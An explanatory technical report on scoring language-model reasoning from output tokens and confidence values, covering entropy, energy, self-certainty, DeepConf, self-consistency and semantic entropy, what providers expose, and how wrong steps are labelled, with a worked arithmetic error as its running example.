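# Checking a language model's reasoning from its output tokens and confidence scores, and the limits of doing so

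## What a black-box verifier can see and what it is asked

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a mathematics problem, it usually writes some working and then an answer, and either can be wrong. A verifier is a procedure that examines what the model produced and scores how likely it is to contain an error. Some verifiers read the network's internal state, but a black-box verifier uses only the generated text and, where the model's operator supplies them, the probabilities the model assigned to each piece of that text. From these it computes a confidence score, which is any number that people read as the chance that an answer or a line of the working is right.

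Black-box verification takes little compute, and many users of commercial models have no alternative, but its results are easy to misread. A low score can be fair evidence that an answer is wrong, poor evidence of where the reasoning went wrong, and no evidence of which part of the network failed. Keeping these three questions separate requires some knowledge of where the text and the probabilities come from.

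### From prompt to tokens

Software called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are short strings such as a common word, a fragment of a rare one, a number or a bracket. The model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. The network takes the whole sequence so far and computes one raw number for every token in the vocabulary. That number is the token's logit, and a higher logit makes the token a likelier continuation. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

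$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 5, 3 and 1. Their probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Logits of 15, 13 and 11 give the same probabilities, because adding ten to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor. Converting logits to probabilities loses only their overall level, so a verifier that receives just the probabilities can't compute a score that depends on that level.

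The program that runs the model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end. Before the softmax, the program divides every logit by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the most likely token in the toy example rises from 0.867 to 0.982, so the output varies less from run to run. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, tested token probabilities as a sign of failure in nine models and used a temperature of 0.6 throughout.

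The probability of a whole line is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so researchers work with logarithms and add. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, write the log-probability of a line $y_t$, given the question $x$ and all earlier lines $y_{<t}$, as

$$\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \sum_{j} \log P(y_{t,j} \mid x, y_{<t}, y_{t,<j})$$

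where $y_{t,j}$ is the line's $j$-th token. A line of four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.99 has a log-probability of about −0.39, which corresponds to a probability of 0.68. Each term depends on the text before it, mistakes included. Once a wrong number is in the sequence, the model computes how to continue a text that contains the wrong number.

### Reasoning traces and steps

The text between the question and the final answer is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A model generates it in the same way as the rest of its output. The programmer Armin Ronacher illustrates this with gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI that use special marker tokens to separate the reasoning from the answer.

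A short trace from Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, will serve as the running example. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model from Meta, evaluate thousands of randomly generated arithmetic expressions. One of these was (7\*((5+9)+7)). After a remark about the order of operations, the model wrote three numbered steps:

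1. the innermost parentheses, 5 + 9 = 14
2. a multiplication by 7, 7 \* 14 = 98
3. an addition of 7, 98 + 7 = 105

It gave 105 as its answer. The right answer is 147, since 14 + 7 = 21 and 7 \* 21 = 147.

Here the steps are obvious because the model numbered them. In general, whoever builds the verifier decides what counts as a step. Zhao and colleagues split their traces automatically with a text-matching rule. On word problems, their instructions for judging steps count even a phrase like "Let's solve this step by step" as a correct step. Wei and colleagues use "units", which can be as large or small as the user needs and include the sentences of the question and the parts of the answer. Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, ignore sentence boundaries and slide a 30-word window along the trace, 15 words at a time.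 The choice affects what a claim to have found an error means. A verifier that cuts a trace into halves will often pick the half that contains the error, but this tells a reader very little about where the error is.

### Levels of access, and a quarrel over names

Verifiers differ in how much of the model's internals they use. A gray-box verifier reads hidden activations, the lists of numbers that the network's layers pass to one another before the model computes its logits. A typical one is a probe, a small classifier trained to tell right steps from wrong ones by their activations. A white-box verifier tries to trace how particular components produced the output. Zhao and colleagues do this by replacing some of the network's modules with trained substitutes, called transcoders, whose internal features are mostly inactive at any moment and often have a meaning people can understand. They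 then draw an attribution graph, an approximate map of which features influenced an output token and by how much.

That much is fairly settled, but papers disagree on whether a method that uses logits is black-box. Zhao and colleagues count a method as black-box if it uses the generated text or the final logits. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues class logits and token probabilities as white-box, along with activations, and reserve "black-box" for methods that use only text. About a month later, Wei and colleagues called their method black-box even though it requires log-probabilities or logits.

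| What the verifier reads | Zhao and colleagues | Boubnovski Martell and colleagues | Term from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text alone | black-box | black-box | text only |
| Text with logits or log-probabilities | black-box | white-box | black-box |
| Hidden activations | gray-box | white-box | gray-box |
| Components traced through the computation | white-box | white-box | white-box |

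Both usages are reasonable. Logits are outputs and do not show the computation that produced them, which supports the wider sense of "black-box". The narrower sense fits a customer who sends a prompt to a company's server and gets back only text. This report uses the wider sense from here on and calls the customer's case "text only". Readers of the original papers should check which sense each one uses, because a method described as black-box may need numbers that a given provider does not supply.

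### What providers expose

Providers have quickly changed how much information they supply, mostly by supplying less. Thoria and colleagues needed log-probabilities for every token of a trace. They ran open-weight models on their own machines and recorded the 200 most likely tokens at each position, which covered around 99% of the probability. They could get only the top 20 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They left out Claude models because no log-probabilities were available for them.

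OpenAI's newer models are more closed than GPT-4o. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 without log-probabilities or custom sampling settings such as temperature (*Changelog*, 2026). *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, says that requests must leave out log-probabilities unless the reasoning effort, which sets how much the model thinks before it replies, is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models adds that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject it. If the rule on log-probabilities carries over to GPT-6.2, users can get token probabilities only from OpenAI's weaker models, and only with reasoning switched off.

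Even when an API returns confidence scores, they may be incomplete. On OpenAI's forum, in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user tested four earlier models with reasoning off, and all four returned the log-probability of the chosen token. When the user asked for two or more of the likeliest tokens, every model except GPT-5.1 failed with a server error, though another user later got twenty from GPT-5.4. Without the alternatives, a verifier can't calculate scores such as entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

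When Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". It was still a black box by any of the definitions above. About a year later, a developer, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that the newer models had stopped returning log-probabilities, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. The reply on Google's forum was that this was intended and applied to all 3.X models. Since 18 September 2026, Google (2026) has also restricted the 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. Google's changelog entry for Gemini 4 Argon, released on 13 October, does not mention log-probabilities.

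The trace has also become harder to get. OpenAI charges for its hosted models' reasoning tokens, which can run to tens of thousands for one reply, but does not show them. A developer can request a summary and can pass the encrypted reasoning back to the model in a later call, but cannot read it. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* describes similar encrypted "thought signatures". The Gemini API also returns summaries, judging by *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, a customer's complaint that they had suddenly stopped appearing. The open-weight gpt-oss models do give the raw trace, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says the hosted models will not do so for the time being.

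For a verifier, a summary is a poor substitute for the full reasoning trace. The trace's token probabilities don't apply to the summary because its sentences aren't the tokens the model sampled on the way to its answer. The summary may also leave out an error in the trace when it compresses ten lines into one, and it can introduce new errors.

As of late 2026, the customers who most need an outside check often have only text, and sometimes just the answer and a summary. Full logits are mainly available to people who hold the weights, who could also look inside the model. One good reason not to is the amount of computation required, which Zhao and colleagues consider too great for routine use of their own white-box method. A company that hosts a model can compute any of these scores internally, whatever it shows its customers.

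### Three questions about one wrong answer

The running example is small enough to check by hand, and it separates three questions that people often treat as one.

A verifier can be asked whether the answer is wrong. In this example it is, because the model wrote 105 and the correct value is 147. The verifier doesn't have the correct value, so it has to estimate the chance of an error from the outputs. Much of the research on confidence scores is about this question, including some presented more broadly as work on reasoning. Thoria and colleagues define a failure as a trace whose final answer is incorrect. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues likewise score whether the chosen multiple-choice option is correct.

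The first wrong step is step 2, which multiplies 7 by 14 even though the question calls for 14 + 7 before any multiplication. From that point on, the model was evaluating 7\*(5+9)+7, a different expression, whose value is 105. Every equation in the trace is true, so checking the three lines with a calculator would not reveal the error. A step is therefore right or wrong only in relation to the question and the steps before it.

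Zhao and colleagues labeled steps on this basis. After each step, they prompted the model to write out the remaining expression, and a program compared its value with that of the original. In the example, the remainder after step 1 should be 7\*(14+7), which still equals 147. After step 2 it is 98 + 7, which equals only 105. This check can miss an error when a wrong remainder happens to have the right value, so a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, also judged each step. The researchers kept only the labels on which the two methods agreed.

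The verifier is asked for only the first wrong step because people disagree about how to judge the steps that follow it. Step 3, for example, correctly adds 7 to 98, but the 98 should not have been there, so some people will call the step right and others will call it wrong. Four of the researchers annotated about 700 steps by hand, with at least two of them on every step. They agreed 87.3% of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned steps that came after an initial error. Zhao and colleagues therefore discarded everything after the first wrong step. This makes the labels cleaner but leaves out the part of a trace where a model might notice its mistake and recover.

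The trace shows that the model multiplied too early, but not what in the network's computation caused the error. Perhaps the network represented the brackets incorrectly, or perhaps it represented them correctly and something else caused the early multiplication. Zhao and colleagues, who had access to the weights, traced the error to an unusually active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. When they suppressed the feature, the model reached 147.

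"Cause" also has a weaker sense that can be tested without looking inside the model. Wei and colleagues delete one unit of a trace at a time, run the edited text through the model, and measure how much the log-probability of each later unit changes. In the running example, this would estimate how much the line 5 + 9 = 14 contributed to the model's writing 7 \* 14 next. This is useful causal information about the written steps, but Wei and colleagues explicitly distinguish it from the mechanisms by which one internal representation affects another, which they do not study.

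## Computing a confidence score

Most confidence scores take only a few lines of arithmetic, and in practice they differ in the access they need. Some use the probabilities at one token, and others use them at every token of the trace. Several need only text but require running the model again. The name "perplexity" stands for two different quantities in the papers below, and one paper prints a popular score without its minus sign, so it helps to work a small example through the formulas.

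### Scores read at a single token

Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens with logits 4, 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.60, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 65.71, so the softmax function gives probabilities of 0.831, 0.112, 0.041 and 0.015.

The simplest score is the maximum probability, $\max_i p_i$, which is 0.83 here. The reasoning is that a model trained to predict text will spread its probability over several tokens when the context doesn't determine which one comes next. The score ignores how the remaining 0.17 is divided among the other tokens, so it is the same whether there is one strong alternative or a thousand weak ones. Thoria and colleagues also compute the margin, the gap between the two highest probabilities. It is 0.72 in the example and would be 0.66 if a single token had all of the remaining 0.17.

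Entropy uses the entire distribution:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The four terms are 0.154, 0.246, 0.132 and 0.064, which sum to about 0.60 nats, the unit for entropy computed with natural logarithms. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and log 4, or 1.39, when four tokens are equally likely. Entropy is easier to picture after raising $e$ to it, which here gives 1.8. The distribution is about as spread out as 1.8 equally likely tokens would be. With base-2 logarithms the same entropy is 0.86 bits. Both units appear in papers, sometimes unlabeled.

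An exact entropy requires the probability of every token, but hosted models that return log-probabilities do so for only the 20 or so most likely tokens. If the remaining 1% of the probability is spread evenly over 100,000 other tokens, they add 0.16 nats to the entropy, more than a quarter of the total in the example. The real distribution over them is less even, so the amount missed is smaller.

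Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant $T$ before taking the maximum probability. A sampling temperature also divides the logits, but temperature scaling is applied after generation, so it doesn't change the text. It is usually used to improve calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the observed frequency of being right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) describes a chat model, trained on human feedback, whose probabilities were badly miscalibrated. Dividing its logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. In the four-token example, dividing by 2.5 would lower the top probability from 0.83 to 0.51.

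*Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* (2024), whose code for these scores other researchers have reused, does the opposite and sets $T$ to 0.7, which raises 0.83 to 0.93. This makes an overconfident model more overconfident, but a verifier that only ranks answers doesn't need calibrated numbers. Temperature can also change the ranking. For example, suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at one position, while at another the top token has 0.5 and five others have 0.1 each. The first position has the higher maximum probability, but at $T = 0.7$ the maxima become 0.64 and 0.67, which reverses the order, because a low temperature shrinks several small probabilities proportionally more than one large one.

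Energy is the only score in this group that depends on the overall level of the logits:

$$E = -T \log \sum_i e^{z_i/T}$$

At $T = 1$ the example's energy is −log 65.71, or −4.19. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed the score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* to recognise pictures unlike an image classifier's training data. Lower energy is supposed to mean a more familiar input. Training raises the logit of the correct label and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities. The sum in the formula depends mostly on the largest logit, so Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs overall.

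They also show why the maximum probability can miss this. At $T = 1$ its logarithm equals the energy plus the largest logit:

$$\log \max_i p_i = E + \max_i z_i$$

In the example, adding the energy, −4.19, to the largest logit, 4, gives −0.19, the logarithm of the maximum probability, 0.83. A familiar input tends to have a lower energy and a higher largest logit, and these two differences cancel when the values are added. A classifier trained on small photographs of objects and animals gave a maximum probability of 1.0 for a familiar kind of picture and 0.99 for a picture of a house number. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11, respectively.

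Adding 3 to every logit in the example, making them 7, 5, 4 and 3, leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the maximum probability, the entropy and the temperature-scaled score stay the same. Only the energy changes, to −7.19. With $T = 1$, putting the log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary into the energy formula in place of logits gives exactly zero at every position, because the probabilities sum to 1. Energy therefore requires raw logits, which in practice means running the model oneself.

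There are two reasons for caution about the theory. First, adding a constant to every logit also leaves the training loss unchanged, so training doesn't directly fix the logits' overall level, and energies from two different models are not comparable. Second, a wrong reasoning step can be a familiar kind of text. The wrong step in the running example, 7 \* 14 = 98, is ordinary arithmetic. Only experiments can show whether energy detects such errors.

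Computing any of these scores requires choosing a token to score. For a multiple-choice answer, the natural choice is the letter. For steps, Zhao and colleagues used the logits of each step's final token, which could mean either the distribution from which the model drew that token or the distribution it computes for the next token after reading that one. In the running example, a score for step 2 would describe the "98" under the first interpretation and the text after it under the second.

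### Scores that cover the trace

A trace can run to thousands of tokens, each with its own distribution. The oldest way to score it uses only the probability of each token that the model actually sampled. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, give the standard definitions for an output of $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$:

$$\text{mean log-likelihood} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{-\text{mean log-likelihood}}$$

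The four-token line in the previous section, whose total log-probability was −0.39, has a mean of about −0.10 and a perplexity of 1.10. We divide by $n$ because every token lowers the total. Even if each token in a 1,000-token trace has a probability of 0.99, the total is about −10, which corresponds to a probability of 0.00004. Ranking traces from lowest to highest perplexity always gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest mean log-likelihood.

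The Chain-of-Embedding paper uses "perplexity" for a different quantity, the average of $-\log \max_i p_i$, which takes the most likely token at each position whether or not the model sampled it and leaves out the exponential. This measures how peaked the distributions were, whereas standard perplexity measures how improbable the text was. Apart from the exponential, the two versions agree if the model always takes the most likely token, but they can differ widely otherwise. If the sampler had drawn the third token in the four-token example, that position would contribute 3.19 to the standard version's average and 0.19 to the paper's.

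Under the second definition, the score at a single token is $-\log \max_i p_i$, which must rank steps exactly as the maximum probability does, because taking a logarithm preserves order. Zhao and colleagues took their code from the Chain-of-Embedding paper and read one token per step, yet they report somewhat different results for "perplexity" and maximum probability. Their code must do something that the published descriptions leave out.

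A different model from the one that wrote the trace can compute the probabilities. In *Reasoning or Fluency?*, Kim and Kim (2026) used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open-weight model, to score the traces of larger models. Customers who receive only text can do the same if they get the actual trace rather than a summary. The score is then based on the small model's probabilities for the text, not on the confidence of the model that wrote it.

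Self-certainty, the score that Kang and colleagues prefer, ignores which token the model sampled and measures how far each distribution is from a uniform one, in which all $V$ tokens of the vocabulary are equally likely:

$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \log\big(V \cdot p(j \mid x, y_{<i})\big)$$

For each position, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the model's, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. It is zero for a uniform distribution and grows as the distribution becomes more peaked. The four-token example scores 1.05. Kim and Kim print the formula without the minus sign and then select the trace with the highest score. As printed, the formula would select the trace with the flattest distributions, so the error is presumably in the printed formula and not in their program.

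Entropy weights each token's term by its probability, so very unlikely tokens contribute little. Self-certainty weights all tokens equally, and since nearly every token in a large vocabulary is unlikely, the score depends mainly on how unlikely those tokens are. In the example, lowering the last logit from 0 to −10 makes a token with a 1.5% chance practically impossible. This barely changes the top probability (0.83 to 0.84) and lowers entropy only from 0.60 to 0.52, but it raises self-certainty from 1.05 to 3.53. The full score also needs log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, far more than any of the hosted interfaces described earlier returns.

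Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use a shortened version in their method, DeepConf. At position $i$ it averages over just the $k$ likeliest tokens:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P_i(j)$$

With $k = 4$ the example scores 2.44, which is its self-certainty plus log 4. The two scores always differ by a constant when $k$ covers the entire vocabulary. With $k = 2$ the same distribution scores 1.19, so values computed with different $k$ can't be compared. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses $k = 5$ instead of DeepConf's original 20 to save memory and storage. It also normalises the score with a constant of 8, chosen from the range of values in preliminary runs, but no scaling makes $C_i$ a probability of being right.

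A high average of negative logarithms means high confidence because the most likely token is only one of the $k$ tokens averaged. When it has more of the probability, the others have less, and their larger negative logarithms raise the average. With $k = 1$, a high score would mean low confidence. The score is also misleading when the distribution is flat over many more than $k$ tokens. With $k = 5$, a top token at 0.9 followed by four at 0.025 scores 2.97, but a flat distribution over 1,000 tokens scores 6.91 and so looks much more confident. Such flat distributions are probably rare in worked mathematics, but they are a reason to check the score before using it on freer text.

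### What aggregation discards

A trace-level score combines thousands of token values into one number, and the method of combining them can matter as much as the formula for each token's confidence. For example, a trace might have 1,000 tokens, each with a confidence of 10 except for 50 consecutive tokens near the middle, where it drops to 2.

The mean is 9.6, the same as for a trace with a confidence of 9.6 at every token, so averaging discards where the drop occurs and how deep it is. The drop affects the mean even less in a longer trace. In a trace of 10,000 tokens, the same 50 tokens would lower the mean only to 9.96.

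Kang and colleagues defend averaging by arguing that an early mistake also reduces confidence in the steps after it, so its effect accumulates. They illustrate this with a single pair of solutions to a quadratic equation, one of which goes wrong in its first step. The later calculations in that solution are correct given the mistake, but their self-certainty is lower than that of the corresponding steps in the correct solution, while perplexity hardly differs. However, if confidence recovers after a mistake because the rest of the text follows naturally from it, the error will barely lower the mean.

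Fu and colleagues take the opposite view, that a few confident stretches can hide a breakdown. They average $C_i$ over a sliding window of, for example, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens to get the group confidence. They define three scores for the trace: the lowest group confidence, the mean of the lowest 10% of group confidences, and the tail confidence, which is the mean token confidence over the last 2,048 tokens. With windows of 50 tokens, the imaginary trace has a lowest group confidence of 2. Its bottom-10% score is about 5.8, because most of the affected windows only partly overlap the drop. Its tail confidence over the last 100 tokens is 10, because the drop happened earlier.

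The minimum keeps only the worst window, so it doesn't show how many bad windows there were or whether the model later corrected itself. It also tends to be lower for longer traces because they contain more windows. Thoria and colleagues' maximum features, which take the most uncertain single token in a stretch, share this property. Fu and colleagues link sharp drops in confidence to words such as "wait" and "however", and argue that these disrupt the reasoning and lead to errors. But a model may also write "wait" just before it catches a mistake, and the minimum doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

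A score computed from only the final window of tokens ignores the reasoning before it. Fu and colleagues justify this choice by observing that long traces often deteriorate towards the end and that the last steps matter most for the answer. But the last tokens may only restate an answer the model has already reached, and a restatement is easy to predict whether the answer is right or wrong. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues therefore use the second-to-last window in their method.

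The score also depends on the window length. With windows of 200 tokens, the lowest group confidence of the imaginary trace is 8 instead of 2. On a trace shorter than 2,048 tokens, DeepConf's tail confidence is the mean over the whole trace. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) accordingly cuts the window to 64 tokens for problems with shorter solutions. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) varied the window for the bottom-10% score on three sets of questions. As the window grew, the score at first became worse at separating correct traces from incorrect ones, then better again. Fu and colleagues say that DeepConf needs no such tuning, which seems optimistic for traces that differ in length from theirs.

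One practical advantage of the minimum is that it can never rise as a trace grows. A program can therefore stop generating a trace as soon as its group confidence drops below a threshold, because the finished trace's minimum would also be below it. DeepConf sets the threshold separately for each question, using 16 complete "warm-up" traces. Its strict version uses a threshold that only the best 10% of these traces reach, and its lenient version uses one that 90% reach.

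Another option is to record how the token values change over the trace. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) treats the values as a time series and describes it with five numbers: the means over the first quarter, middle half and last quarter of the trace, the slope of a fitted straight line, and how well that line fits. It does this for three kinds of uncertainty.

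One measure of uncertainty is entropy, and another, called committal uncertainty, is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen token. One can rise while the other falls. When two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, committal uncertainty is at its maximum of 0.25, but entropy is only 0.69 nats. When the chosen token has a probability of 0.15 and a thousand others share the rest equally, committal uncertainty falls to 0.13 while entropy rises to about 6.3 nats. Committal uncertainty is also symmetric about $p = 0.5$, so a token with a probability of 0.15 gets the same value as one with 0.85.

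The third kind is an estimate of how well the training data determined the prediction:

$$U_E \approx \left\lVert \nabla_\theta\, p(y \mid v_{<t}, \theta) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights of the network, $v_{<t}$ for the text so far and $y$ for the token in question. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ measures how much the token's probability would change if each weight changed slightly. If a small change in the weights would change the probability a lot, training has not determined that probability precisely. This part of the method is not black-box, because computing the gradient requires the weights and a backward pass, the compute-heavy operation used in training, at every token.

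Grünefeld and colleagues compute each kind of uncertainty twice, once for the next token and once for the final answer, given the trace up to that point. With three kinds of uncertainty, two targets and five numbers for each combination, they get 30 features. The final-answer features need a second forward and backward pass at each token, and they are available only after the trace is complete, because the final answer is not known until then. A verifier with only token probabilities can compute ten of the 30 features, namely the entropy and committal features for the next token.

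Grünefeld and colleagues train a classifier to combine the 30 features into a score, using traces whose answers they have already marked right or wrong. They train a separate classifier for each model and set of questions. Thoria and colleagues also train a classifier, on the mean and maximum of five token-level signals. Unlike the simpler formulas, both methods need labelled examples.

### Scores that question or resample the model

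The remaining scores come from further output. To compute P(True), Kadavath and colleagues give the model the question and a proposed answer, and ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The prompt ends just before the choice, and the score is the probability the model assigns to option (A). Later papers often describe it as the probability of the token "True", which is equivalent only if the model is prompted to respond with that word. P(True) requires one more call, in which the model processes the question and answer but generates almost nothing. For a long solution, processing that input takes most of the computation.

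The basic version tends to give values near 50% and is poorly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues improved it by showing the model five of its own sampled answers, including the one being checked, before asking about that one. The model therefore has to generate five answers and then respond to the final question. They also put 20 solved examples of the task in the prompt, which improved calibration but requires questions with known answers.

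Unlike P(True), verbalised confidence doesn't need a token probability, because the model states its confidence in words or digits in its reply. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, asked a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for an answer followed by its confidence, from 0% to 100%. This takes no extra call and only a few extra tokens. It is less clear what the number measures, since a model may give one answer with 100% confidence and, when sampled again, a different answer with 95%, and those two confidence figures can't both be right.

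Podolak and Verma suspected that the confidence a model states mostly summarises the alternatives that appear in its reasoning. To vary the amount of reasoning, they set a token budget and added the word "Wait" whenever the model stopped early. They also gave the finished reasoning to a second model and asked it to predict the final answer, with a probability for each candidate. These probabilities can serve as confidence scores. Computing them requires one call to the second model and the full reasoning trace, which many providers now withhold.

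Self-consistency computes a confidence score without asking the model how confident it is. It samples $K$ separate traces for the same question, extracts their final answers and takes the most common one. The score is the fraction of traces that gave that answer. The method needs only the output text, but a program must be able to tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and hard for essays.

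The computation needed for this score grows in direct proportion to $K$, the number of traces. With only four traces, the share can only be 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so many questions tie and the score can't rank them. More samples help but require more computation. Fu and colleagues report that majority voting raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, from 68% to 82% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. This took 511 additional traces per question and 100 million additional tokens in all.

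With access to token probabilities, the votes can carry weights. DeepConf adds up the confidence of the traces behind each answer, often after discarding the least confident traces. Such sums depend on the scale of the score. If confidences run from 15 to 17, the most confident trace counts only 13% more than the least confident. Kang and colleagues instead rank the $N$ traces by confidence and give the trace with rank $r$ a weight of

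$$(N - r + 1)^p$$

With $p = 0$, every trace counts equally. As $p$ grows, the most confident trace eventually determines the result alone. Suppose the most confident of three traces answers 147 and the other two answer 105. With $p = 0$, 105 wins by two votes to one. With $p = 1$, the answers tie at three each, and with $p = 2$, 147 wins by nine to five.

Semantic entropy extends the idea to answers that differ in wording. Podolak and Verma follow the procedure of Farquhar and colleagues, who published it in *Nature* in 2024. They sample ten answers at a temperature of 1, have a second model, GPT-4o mini, put answers with the same meaning into clusters, and compute the entropy of the cluster sizes:

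$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_c q_c \log q_c$$

where $q_c$ is the share of the answers in cluster $c$. If five answers say that Charles Babbage was born in Cambridge and two say London, the result is 0.86 bits. "Cambridge" and "Cambridge, UK" count as one answer here, although their tokens differ.

In Podolak and Verma's tests, which used short answers without any reasoning, semantic entropy took about 218 generated tokens per question, against 15 for a direct answer with verbalised confidence. If each sample includes a full trace, ten samples require ten traces, plus the clustering. Measuring how much the answers overlap as strings can replace the clustering and takes less computation. The Chain-of-Embedding paper does this with five answers, after inserting random spaces or tabs into the question to vary the output. Word overlap is a crude test of meaning, though, because two long solutions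 can share most of their words and still reach different results.

Boubnovski Martell and colleagues also work from text alone but look inside the trace. They ask a multiple-choice question without showing the options and sample four traces. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, then processes the last window but one of each trace and each of the options. The option with the smallest average distance $D_j$ becomes the answer, and its confidence is

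$$\frac{e^{\beta D_{\hat{y}}}}{\sum_j e^{\beta D_j}}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the chosen option and $\beta$ is a single number fitted on questions with known answers. It came out negative, so closer options get higher probabilities. For open questions somebody, or another model, first has to supply the candidate answers.

### Access and cost

Scores computed from the original output need no extra model calls, but they can still add computing time. Kang and colleagues describe the overhead of self-certainty as almost nothing, because the model computes the distributions anyway. But the Chain-of-Embedding paper found that on hard questions with long answers, computing the distributions could take about as long as generating the text. The difference probably depends on whether the program updates the score during generation or computes it afterwards. Saving all the distributions for later also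 takes a lot of storage, since a trace of 10,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 has a billion probabilities.

In the table, "extra cost" means whatever comes on top of producing one answer with its trace.

| Score | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability, margin | top one or two log-probabilities | none |
| Entropy, temperature scaling | log-probabilities of all tokens, or a top-20 approximation | none |
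| Energy | raw logits | none |
| Mean log-likelihood, perplexity | log-probability of each sampled token | none |
| Self-certainty | log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every position | none |
| DeepConf | top 5 to 20 log-probabilities at every position | none for one finished trace; 16 warm-up traces for early stopping |
| Uncertainty profile | log-probabilities for ten features, weights for all 30 | labelled traces; backward passes at every token for the full set |
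| P(True) | log-probability of one option | one short call; four more answers in the five-sample version |
| Verbalised confidence | text | a few tokens |
| Self-consistency | text | $K - 1$ more traces |
| Semantic entropy | text | usually five to ten answers, plus clustering |
| Distance to candidate answers | text of the trace | three more traces, embedding calls, labelled questions |

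## Testing whether a score detects errors

A confidence score is useful only if low values tend to accompany errors. Checking this requires labeling every item as right or wrong and computing a statistic that compares the labels with the scores. The choice of label and statistic can change the result as much as the choice of score.

### Wrong answers and wrong steps

The usual label is whether the final answer is wrong. When the answer is a number, a program can compare it with a reference answer. To label the first wrong step, an expert has to read the trace closely. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which six annotators independently read 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, 86% of the time on whether the trace contained an error, and only 43% of the time on the exact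 step.

The two labels can also differ for the same trace. In their main study, Yeadon and colleagues labelled 237 solutions by three leading models of early 2026 to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems. Of these, 83 had a wrong answer, 130 were correct throughout, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error. Those 24 count as successes under the first label and failures under the second.

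*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had experts mark the first wrong step in solutions by weaker open-weight models. Among solutions with a right answer, errors appeared in 3.5% of those to grade-school word problems and 51.8% of those to the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. Different definitions of an error probably account for part of the difference from the physics study. *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity, whereas Yeadon and colleagues don't call a plausible claim false just because the model failed to support it.

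A result for one label is therefore weak evidence about the other. An answer-level test compares whole traces, while a step-level test compares single lines, many of them from the same trace. The running example gives an answer-level test one wrong item and a step-level test one right step and one wrong step, with step 3 discarded. Errors are also much rarer among steps. The Llama model that Zhao and colleagues studied got 24% of its answers to grade-school word problems wrong, but only 6.6% of the labelled steps were wrong.

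### Measuring how well a score ranks errors

Suppose a verifier estimates the chance of error for six answers, two of which are wrong:

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of error | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Label | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | right |

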